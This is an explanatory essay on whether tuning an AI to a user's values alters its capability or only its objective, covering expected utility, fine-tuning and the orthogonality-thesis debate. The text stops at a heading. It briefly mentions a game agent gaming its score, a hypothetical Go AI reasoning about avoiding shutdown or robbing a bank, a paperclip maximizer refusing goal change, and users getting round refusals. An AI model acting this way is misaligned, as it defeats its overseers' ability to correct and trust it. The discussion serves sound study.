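# Does tuning an AI system to a user's values change its intelligence or only its objective?

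## What does it mean to tune an AI system to a user's values?

Tuning an AI system to a user's values means changing it so that it aims for the outcomes the user prefers. The change can be as small as adjusting one number in a route planner or as large as a new round of training for a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who make such changes usually want the system to suit the user better without getting worse at its work, but it is not obvious that they can always have both.

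An objective is whatever a system's choices aim at, whether someone wrote it down as a function or an observer inferred it from behaviour. Intelligence, in the instrumental sense, is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. A strong chess player who decides to lose to a child changes her objective but keeps her skill. Her results still get worse, so it helps to distinguish capability (what a system can do under suitable conditions) from performance (how well it does on a given test, which also depends on what it tends to do).

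### Expected utility

The standard way to write an objective down comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the field as a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. Its orthodox version, expected utility theory, gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. It then weights each utility by how likely the outcome is. For an action a,

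EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P(o given a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of o. The best action is the one with the highest total.

U is the only term on the right that concerns what the agent wants. P concerns how the world works, and a system with poor information gets it wrong whatever its goal. The formula only scores candidate actions, so a working machine also needs a search to generate them. Replacing U with another user's utilities leaves the predictions and the search unchanged.

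An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows that changing U alone can change a decision. Someone planning a walk puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella therefore scores 5, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so she leaves it at home. The chance of rain is the same and she still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but she now minds getting wet less, compared with the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. An objective in this sense therefore includes how much better one outcome is than another. However, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant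 to all of them, does not change any choice.

### One planner, two users

Suppose a delivery planner has three routes to choose from. It converts minutes into money at the user's own rate, adds the expense, and picks the lowest total. (Utility here is just the total cost with a minus sign in front.)

| Route | Minutes | Euros | Total at 1 euro a minute | Total at 50 cents a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
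| A | 30 | 9 | 39 | 24 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 42 | 22 |
| C | 45 | 6 | 51 | 28.50 |

Route A saves 10 minutes over route B but costs 7 euros more, so the choice switches when a user values a minute at 70 cents. A user who values a minute at 1 euro gets route A, and one who values it at 50 cents gets route B. The planner uses the same map, estimates and arithmetic for both users, so it is no cleverer for one than for the other.

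Route C is slower and more expensive than B, so no exchange rate between time and money makes it the best choice. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) calls the options that survive this kind of comparison, here A and B, a Pareto coverage set. The set contains a best option for every user who never considers an option worse because it improves on one measure. A planner that picks C for someone who wants to save both time and money has made a mistake, perhaps in its map or its search, and a critic can see that without knowing the user's rate.

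A planner can also choose the wrong route because its predictions are wrong. Suppose route A crosses a bridge that closes one day in five, adding 20 minutes. The expected time on A rises to 34 minutes and the first user's expected cost to 43 euros, so she should now take B at 42. A planner with no record of the closures will keep sending her along A. Better data about the bridge would fix this without any change to her rate of 1 euro a minute, which was already correct.

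Airlines tune their flight computers in a similar way. Edwards (2015) describes the cost index, a single number that balances the cost of time against the cost of fuel. Flying faster burns more fuel, while flying slower raises crew and maintenance costs. The aircraft's flight management system uses the airline's index to calculate the speed, so changing the index can change the speed without changing the system.

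### Where a user's values can enter

The rate per minute and the cost index are both parts of an explicit utility function, which a person can find in the system and edit. Many AI systems have no such function, so tuning them to a user's values means changing the reward used in training, the weights of a trained model, or the text the model reads when it is used.

If a system has an **explicit utility function**, editing it leaves the rest of the system unchanged by construction, but the existing search may not suit every new objective. For example, a route-finder that adds up scores for each road cannot properly serve a user who only cares whether they arrive by nine, because that preference is not a sum over roads. The route-finder always lacked the ability this user needs, so changing its objective did not make it less capable. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning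 and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) raises the same difficulty for systems that learn, since many of the methods assume that rewards add up from step to step and some human preferences break that assumption.

One way to tune a system is through the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The objective therefore affects which abilities the system develops. A courier robot trained only for speed gets no practice at avoiding tolls, so if its owner later wants to save money, it will lack the skill she needs. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual workflow, in which engineers combine everything that matters into a single reward, watch the resulting behaviour, and adjust the reward until they like what they see. When preferences change, the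 engineers have to retrain or update the system. Hayes and colleagues recommend learning a set of policies in advance, each best for a different trade-off, so that the user can switch between them.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, put the whole set into one policy that takes the user's preference as an input. For a simplified setting, and under mild conditions, they proved that each preference has exactly one best trade-off and that a small change in the preference shifts the result by at most a fixed multiple of that change. On eight test tasks, their method had the best average rank among recent methods for covering the range of trade-offs. This gives a trained system something close to the planner's replaceable number. However, the policy had to learn what to do for each preference, so it is not guaranteed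 to be equally skilled for all of them.

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that in training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and each time an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable.

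This stage produces a base model, which continues text and does not follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a tuned one respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly name George W. Bush. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B then moves on to the governor of Florida and drifts into what looks like stray text from web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training as an assistant, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

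Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers usually start by training it on instructions paired with good answers, with the same next-token method they used to train the base model. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Barolo also describes a technique that needs fewer computing resources and trains small add-on matrices, called adapters, which developers can swap in and out. This makes a separate adapter for each user conceivable.

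Preference tuning trains a language model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Annotators compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to predict their verdicts by giving each answer a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons. Lambert points out that at best a reward model compresses preferences with many dimensions into one number. He also warns that "value" means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment.

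These methods do not separate weights for aims from weights for skills, so an update meant to change one can also change the other. Tuning can also raise test scores substantially. Lambert cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the later stages of training and left most of the original text-prediction training unchanged. He thinks such gains draw out ability the base model already had, but that this explanation fits light tuning better than the heavy reinforcement learning now common in frontier models.

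A user can also tell the model what she cares about, either in a request or in a profile that the system stores and adds to each conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users often set goals in ordinary language for AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools with little supervision. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't change what the model could do under suitable conditions. It may still change how well the model does the task at hand, because the profile and the task are part of the same text and both influence every token that follows. Barolo adds that performance falls when text fills the model's context window, and that models pay less attention to material in the middle of a long text than to material at the ends. A two-page profile of a user's tastes could therefore make the model worse at a calculation she asks for.

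Editing an explicit utility function or a model's input text therefore doesn't change capability, though editing the text may still lower performance. Changing the reward or the weights can change capability, and only measurement will show whether it has.

### Instructions, values and idealized values

"What the user wants" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system: instructions, intentions, preferences revealed by behaviour, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, interests, and moral values. A simpler division into the user's instructions, her actual values and her idealized values is enough to show where the system's ability matters.

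Suppose the driver types "take the fastest route". Taken literally, this means route A. Her last hundred trips suggest that she values a minute at about 50 cents, so she may be annoyed to find that she has paid 7 euros to save ten minutes. Literal obedience has often gone wrong in AI as well. Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which got a high score by going in circles and never finished the race.

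Her idealized values are the ones she would hold with better information and sounder reasoning. If she saw how much she spent on tolls in a year, she might well put a different price on her time. Gabriel argues for this correction on the grounds that people choose things that harm them, and that people who have had little learn not to expect more. But he doubts that it goes far enough, because on Hume's view someone with perfect information and perfect reasoning about means could still pursue any end, including harm to themselves or others.

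A system can follow an instruction literally while knowing little about the person who gave it. Gabriel argues that understanding the intention behind the instruction may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including customs and institutions. A system that improves at this gets better at predicting the user. Some of what is called tuning to a user's values therefore makes the system more intelligent, even if intelligence means only skill at achieving given goals. But the system may not act on what it has learned, just as a salesman can know a customer's tastes and have no wish to serve them.

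Gabriel also questions what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical part of alignment first and load in whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning maximizes total reward, which suits moral theories that also maximize a total, such as utilitarianism, better than it suits rights that no gain elsewhere may override. A driver who refuses to pass a school at closing time, however much time or money it would save, holds a value that a sum of minutes and euros represents poorly. If Gabriel is right, the method engineers use to make a system capable can limit which values they can give it.

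### Possibility, evidence and practice

Whether tuning changes a system's intelligence or only its objective involves three separate questions, which can have different answers. One is whether every goal can be combined with every level of ability. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any goal can. The delivery planner confirms this for every rate a user could type in, but the planner is a narrow machine, and the thesis is also meant to cover far more capable agents.

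An observer sees the planner send a driver along route A, over the unreliable bridge. The planner may have no record of the closures and price a minute at 1 euro. Or it may have the record and price a minute at 1.20 euros, in which case A costs 49.80 euros on average and B costs 50. The driver takes route A either way, so the observer cannot tell from that one trip whether the planner lacks the record or puts a higher price on time.

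In practice, the methods engineers use to change a system's objective may also affect its abilities. Preference tuning might reduce a language model's performance on other tasks, a loss researchers call an alignment tax, or it might improve it. The tax could be large even if the orthogonality thesis is true, because the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, while the tax depends on how a particular training run changes a model's weights.

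## Can any goal be combined with any level of intelligence?

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A woman who drives to the station to catch a train to see her sister has several goals, but perhaps only seeing her sister is final. The others are instrumental goals, which she pursues because they help her see her sister. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any final goal can be combined with more or less any level of intelligence. Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and later writers quote his wording of it.

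Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal", which means at right angles. He pictures them as the two axes of a graph where nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. The agents people build may still occupy only a small part of the graph.

Bostrom is partly correcting a habit of assuming that other minds want what humans want. He points out that the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains would look nearly identical. A machine need not care about food, company or its reputation. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximizer has since become the standard example.

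Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the instrumental sense, so part of the thesis follows from the definition. The same search for a good plan can serve any goal, just as the delivery planner served drivers who valued a minute differently. The rest of the thesis needs an argument, because a very intelligent agent would know a great deal about the world, people and itself, and the thesis is that none of this knowledge would force a particular goal on it.

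Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system, such as a thermostat, may not have enough memory to hold complex motives. A goal may have to be integrated with the way the agent makes decisions, because a stored goal that the program never uses doesn't affect its behavior. That integration takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid also might not stay intelligent for long.

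In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, Armstrong concedes that it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. These exceptions rule out almost nothing a user might ask for. Memory is the limit most likely to matter in practice, since a small program can plan well with a single price per minute but can't store everything its user cares about.

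### Hume and the motivating belief

David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A walker who expects rain picks up her umbrella only because she also wants to stay dry. On Hume's view, even beliefs about what is good cannot motivate someone without a desire. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, connect the orthogonality thesis with Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. They conclude that good goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter.

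One objection to the claim that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence starts from the fact that a more intelligent agent presumably has more true beliefs. If some true beliefs motivate whoever holds them, sufficiently intelligent agents must share certain motives. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, calls this the motivating belief objection. It fails if Hume was right, because then there are no such beliefs.

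Philosophers still disagree about Hume's view, but Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override anything its beliefs motivate it to do. It might be highly intelligent without having the beliefs that would motivate it. Or someone might be able to build a powerful optimizer so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

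These replies are not equally convincing. Moral realists think that there are moral facts whatever anyone believes, and a committed one can answer that moral beliefs are exactly the ones that override other desires. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* makes this point, and adds that the alien optimizer is hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as corresponding to a belief. The suggestion that intelligence may not bring the motivating beliefs is harder to refute. A planner needs accurate beliefs about whatever affects its plans, but it may not need any about what is good. To predict people, it would have to know a lot about what they consider good, yet it could know that they condemn theft without believing that theft is wrong.

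### Future-Tuesday-Indifference

Some philosophers use "rational" to mean more than being good at achieving one's goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, though when Tuesday arrives he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no reason for the exception. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational.

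Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be intelligent. He might forecast his pain exactly, book dental surgery without anaesthetic for a Tuesday because it is cheaper, and pay in advance because he knows he will want to cancel on the day. In terms of the expected utility formula, his probabilities are accurate, his search for plans is excellent, and only his utilities are strange.

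Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis* that if such an agent can build a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy), refusing to call it intelligent does not make it less powerful. The narrow definition therefore suits anyone who wants to know what a system could do, but it leaves out good judgement about what is worth doing, which many people would also count as part of intelligence.

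### From an ideal agent to one people could build

Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, which nobody can build. AIXI considers every computable account of its surroundings, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. People can define a reward for reaching any goal they can measure, and AIXI would pursue whichever reward it is given about as well as any agent could.

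No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong next considers agents that could exist in the real world. He imagines giving an AIXI-like agent a goal, G, and asking it to design a smaller agent to achieve G in our world. If it succeeds, an efficient real-world agent with goal G is possible, even though its designer could not exist. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible has to believe that every attempt to design one would fail, even one by a human society with huge resources and a million years to work, and that no training or evolution could produce one. Since a society is itself a kind of agent, they also have to believe that a rich society that badly wanted G could not achieve it.

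The imaginary designer can succeed only if a suitable design exists, so the thought experiment cannot prove that one does. The point about societies is more persuasive, because people have organized themselves efficiently around many aims, from building cathedrals to committing genocide.

In a related argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky supposes that aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. They would need to know how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many. These are questions of fact, and the answers are the same whatever the reason for asking. So there could be an agent that uses those answers to choose its actions without being paid, because paperclips are its final goal. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and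 Nate Soares, makes the same argument using tiny titanium cubes. For any mind that can calculate how to make the cubes, there is another possible mind in which that calculation directly controls its actions.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two versions of the thesis. In the weak form, at least one possible agent design pursues paperclips. In the strong form, such an agent also need not be any more twisted, inefficient or complicated than the task of making paperclips requires. The payment argument supports the weak form well but the strong form less well, because the people in the story also bring other motives to their work, such as curiosity, concern for their health and a wish to get on with their colleagues. The argument assumes that a paperclip maximizer could do all the useful things these motives lead people to do, simply by recognizing that those things are useful.

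Yudkowsky accepts that the intuitive claim would be wrong if some goals were especially hard for an agent to preserve as it modified itself. He reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers it a significant possibility, though not the most likely one, that only some goals can be stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves.

Armstrong's later steps concern agents that people could build. The thesis is trivially true for an AI with an explicit utility function, because engineers can swap that function for another. Neural networks and humans have no such function, so for them he appeals to the range of human motives, which includes those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. He thinks that people who could build a human-level AI could build one with any goal that some human has had.

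Threats further widen the range of goals an intelligent agent will pursue. Someone with a gun to her head will carefully fill in forms or walk dogs, and the gun doesn't change her intelligence. An engineer could combine the threatened agent and the threat in a single program, which would then work towards whatever the threatening part could measure.

For superhuman AI, Armstrong imagines an Oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If a human-level AI with goal G were connected to the Oracle, it could ask about its options and choose the one that best serves G. The pair would be a superintelligent system with goal G. To reject this conclusion, a sceptic has to claim that nobody could build an Oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

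The pair works like the delivery planner, with forecasts in one part and preferences in another. But the human-level AI may never think to ask about the best plan, so the Oracle would need to suggest plans as well as assess them. For agents people could build, Armstrong concludes that high intelligence constrains goals very little, though he does not claim to have proved the thesis. He makes a strong case against the idea that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals, but admits his case is weaker against the idea that a superintelligence could not have some kinds of goal.

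### Two senses of intelligence

The thesis is best known as a premise in an argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The other premise is that superintelligent AI, which would far exceed humans in virtually every field, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept each premise on its most charitable reading but reject the argument, because they think the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In their view, instrumental intelligence can be combined with any goal, but it would take general intelligence to put a system beyond human control, and general intelligence is the broad competence of humans, who can think about their goals and revise them.

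Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A program that can reason only about the board is harmless, however well it plays. To be dangerous, it would have to reason about the wider world and work out, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Writers on AI risk assume that a superintelligent player could do this. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing against a young child can see that beating the child soundly is not the point of the game. If a machine can reason broadly enough to consider robbing a bank, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it could not question its goal.

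In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent Go player could consider any thought a human can, but argues that it need not accept the thought as true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Similarly, if "better" just means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, so a machine that reasons well would reject the claim.

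It could also reflect on its goal without changing it, because it needs some standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has is the current one. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. In the notation of expected utility, it compares

EU(keep) = Σ P(o given keep) × U(o)

EU(switch) = Σ P(o given switch) × U(o)

where U in both lines counts paperclips. If it expects to make a million paperclips by keeping its goal and ten by switching, it keeps its goal.

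Häggström also describes a case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the more powerful AI offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine accepts because this leads to more paperclips. Bostrom lists other circumstances in which an agent might change its final goals. For instance, it might want others to trust its promises, or want to free the storage taken up by a part of its utility function that it will hardly ever use.

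People revise their goals even when they aren't under threat. Dung offers two possible explanations in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* Humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Or goals and intelligence may be independent in AI systems but not in humans. Häggström suspects that humans change their goals so readily because they don't clearly know what those goals are.

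Häggström's reply works for an agent that judges everything by one fixed standard. It does not show that every intelligent agent has such a standard, and an engineer might build an agent whose goals shift as it thinks, as a person's do. Bostrom's thesis needs only the possibility of agents with a fixed standard. But Müller and Cannon are right that "intelligence" often means more than skill at achieving goals. If it includes the ability to question one's goals, then a system tuned so that it can no longer question its user's goal has lost some intelligence, even if it plans as well as before.

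### Would an intelligent agent have to be moral?

Häggström's reply assumes that the machine's own goal is its only standard for what is "better". Moral realists disagree, but he says their objection succeeds only if an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it (a view called moral internalism). He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but concedes that if it is true, most of his reasoning fails and a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would probably give up paperclips.

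Each of these views has substantial support among specialists. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The survey did not ask about moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, but Dung says it plays only a minor role in current debates. If the same specialists answered both questions, between 6% and 41% of them lean towards both realism and internalism, and Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

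Even strong internalism may not make a superintelligence safe, because it is a theory of what counts as a genuine moral judgement. Dung asks the reader to imagine an amoralist, say a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and has no inclination to follow it. Internalists do not usually deny that such a person could exist, only that she is making a genuine moral judgement when she says she ought to do something. They can say the same of a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and goes on killing, but that would not make it less dangerous.

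This answers internalism as a theory about what counts as a moral judgement. A stronger view holds that what is right must motivate anything that understands it, and Yudkowsky agrees that this view contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Defenders of the stronger view have to explain what understanding adds to prediction. The cube-making machine in *Orthogonality* could get top marks in a written ethics exam because it can calculate what is right, but it doesn't use the answer to choose its actions. If full understanding requires more than this calculation, Bostrom's reply applies, and an agent could plan superbly without full understanding.

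Another form of the objection rests on the common intuition that smarter people should also be better at moral thinking. Dung describes this intuition in a summary of the paper and repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong draws the opposite lesson from scientists' lives, with examples that include the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician and bomber Ted Kaczynski. Neither argument settles much, because scientists share a human biology and an upbringing among other people, which a machine may lack.

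The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more careful argument, which Dung discusses. Railton points to evidence that psychopaths have cognitive as well as moral deficits, and suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Dung replies that this concerns the ability to reason about morality, whereas the thesis is about goals, and an agent can have that ability without wanting to use it. Dung's reply is enough to defend the thesis, but Railton's suggestion is about what tends to develop together. If he is right, an engineer who changes how a system responds to moral considerations could also damage its other abilities.

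Even if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, users might still have plenty of freedom to choose a system's goals. Many goals may be morally equivalent, as Häggström allows in a footnote, and it is hard to see why morality would determine how much a minute of someone's time is worth. At most, users would be unable to give a very intelligent system morally wrong goals.

### Intelligence that evolved with its values

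Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the separation of intelligence and values. He argues that in living things the two evolved together because both served survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. For example, the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that eating it would make the animal ill. On this account, values are filters that select what deserves attention. Vision, for instance, picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the rest, rather than building a neutral picture of the surroundings.

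Heylighen thinks any real-world intelligence needs such filters because of what AI researchers call the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might matter. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns could go in 30⁶⁰ ways, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could score every one against a utility function. An agent that built a value-free model of the world before considering its goals would never get to act.

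Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem because they learn which continuations are plausible from human text, which was shaped partly by its writers' values. A model asked for a system that maximizes paperclip production will suggest machinery and materials. It will not suggest using people as raw material, because hardly anything in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

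The argument shows that a capable agent needs some way to tell what is relevant, but not that it needs human values. What is relevant depends on the goal. Chess programs play far better than any human. They don't need to examine 10⁸⁸ games because they estimate how promising each position is, and those estimates concern only winning at chess. Dung notes that researchers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, as long as the rewards are not too rare, and that large models have become very good at maximizing something as simple as a video game score.

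Yudkowsky replies similarly to the claim that a machine without curiosity would fall behind. If curiosity leads to knowledge that helps make paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer will see this and investigate, without valuing knowledge for its own sake. Heylighen could answer that a search without built-in values cannot finish the task of seeing what will help. This difficulty is serious for an agent that has to work everything out from its final goal, but less so for one that has learned good habits of investigation, which can serve many goals.

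Heylighen's own account of language models also weakens his conclusion about them. Users sometimes ask for help with bombs or blackmail, so developers have to train models to refuse, and people find ways around the refusals. A model that needs this training can already do some of what it refuses to do, so its knowledge and values are not joined closely enough to limit it to good ends.

The courier robot that never learned to avoid tolls shows why Dung's claim about learning is harder to dismiss. He leaves open whether training on many different rewards could give a system the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need, or whether only some rewards would work. If only some would, the goals people can give such a system through training are more limited than the thesis suggests.

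### Moving an existing system to a new goal

Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility. Giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might not be easy in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. *Orthogonality* likewise notes that any method of producing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

Yudkowsky defends the claim that for every goal, some possible agent could pursue it intelligently, not the claim that every intelligent agent could take on every goal. For example, AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run, can only pursue goals about its own input, such as maximizing a reward signal. Its designers could not easily make it pursue the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world. Some other design could pursue that goal, and Yudkowsky's claim requires only that such a design be possible.

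Armstrong, too, says that he is not claiming that goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. In one of his methods for producing new goals, an engineer flips a few bits in a working AI or adds some bugs, creating an agent with different goals that is probably somewhat less intelligent. Evolution or other improvements might then restore its intelligence, while undoing part of the change in its goals. Armstrong's paper defends the thesis and uses this method to show how many goals are possible, but the method is also an example of a change of goals that lowers ability.

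How hard it is to change an AI system's goal depends on how the system is built. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes an argument for this by a researcher who writes under the name Beren. A system with a separate world model, goal and planner can plan for a new goal. Many trained systems don't have these separate parts. They learn a policy directly from the reward, and a policy that is ideal for one reward may do very badly under another.

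Developers often prefer these systems because they take less computation to run. They do most of their computation during training and don't have to search for a plan each time they act. They can also ignore any feature of the world that is irrelevant to the reward. This specialization saves computation but makes the system hard to redirect. Suppose a chess program has learned which positions tend to lead to checkmate. If its owner switched it to a variant where the aim is to lose all one's pieces, it could still move the pieces correctly, but its evaluations of positions would be nearly useless.

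A commenter on the post objects that Beren's argument does not contradict the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that each goal has some possible AI to pursue it. Another replies that people often use the thesis as if it meant more, for example that a simple AI with a silly goal would keep that goal as it became superintelligent. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly criticizes writers on AI risk for moving from the possibility claim to stronger ones. The commenters can both be right, because Beren's argument is consistent with Bostrom's thesis but counts against inferring from it that engineers can change a system's goal without a tradeoff.

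*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, grants that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible but argues that it would not last. Whenever its understanding of the world changed, it would have to work out again what counts as a paperclip. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid this extra work and win. The essay doesn't measure how much work this is, and it might be tiny. One commenter points out that ants thrive without much intelligence. A machine with no rivals would also face less competitive pressure, though the essay argues that some would always remain. The same basic worry applies to a user's ordinary goals, which depend on concepts such as "a fair price" or "a quiet street". A system that revises those concepts may end up pursuing something slightly different.

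Suppose the owner of the courier robot wants to save money instead of time, and an engineer retrains the robot. It might keep its knowledge of the streets and learn about tolls. It might forget shortcuts that no longer earn a reward. Or it might learn something about traffic that makes it better at saving both time and money. All three outcomes are compatible with the orthogonality thesis. A robot that is excellent at saving money is possible, but the easiest way to get one may be to train it from the beginning.

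## Does a measure of intelligence already contain a goal?

To find out whether retraining has made the courier robot more or less intelligent, someone has to test it before and after, and the test needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. Once the robot has learned to save money, it will probably do worse on a test that counts minutes saved and better on one that counts euros saved. The best-known general measure of machine intelligence deals with this by averaging an agent's results over a vast range of goals.

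### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and proposed their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, so the definition covers people, dogs and programs. They allow that something without a goal could be intelligent in an abstract sense, but their definition requires a goal because otherwise nobody could observe the intelligence and it would make no practical difference.

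The agent has to learn what its goal is. If engineers built the goal in, testers could only test that agent on one goal. Explaining the goal in words would exclude every agent that doesn't understand language, and it doesn't work well even with a dog. Legg and Hutter therefore use the method of animal trainers. As in reinforcement learning, the environment sends a reward after each action, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. The goal is fixed in a narrow sense, just as a dog in training may only ever want treats, but it is flexible in a broader sense because the trainer decides what earns a treat.

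*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a combination of dynamics, which determine how the world responds to actions, and a reward function, which determines what each result is worth. Changing the goal therefore changes the environment. One of the paper's examples is a guessing game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if she is right. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so a good player always says "one". If the game pays for wrong guesses instead, the coins behave as before, but a good player says "none" or "two". In this framework the second game is a different environment because its reward function is different.

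Legg and Hutter's formula for the intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score, π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the programming language, so the formula also needs a reference machine, an idealized computer on which the programs run.

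The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment, and it halves with every extra bit in the environment's description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about 1 in a million. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth, which an examiner would mark wrong.

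### From a random agent to AIXI

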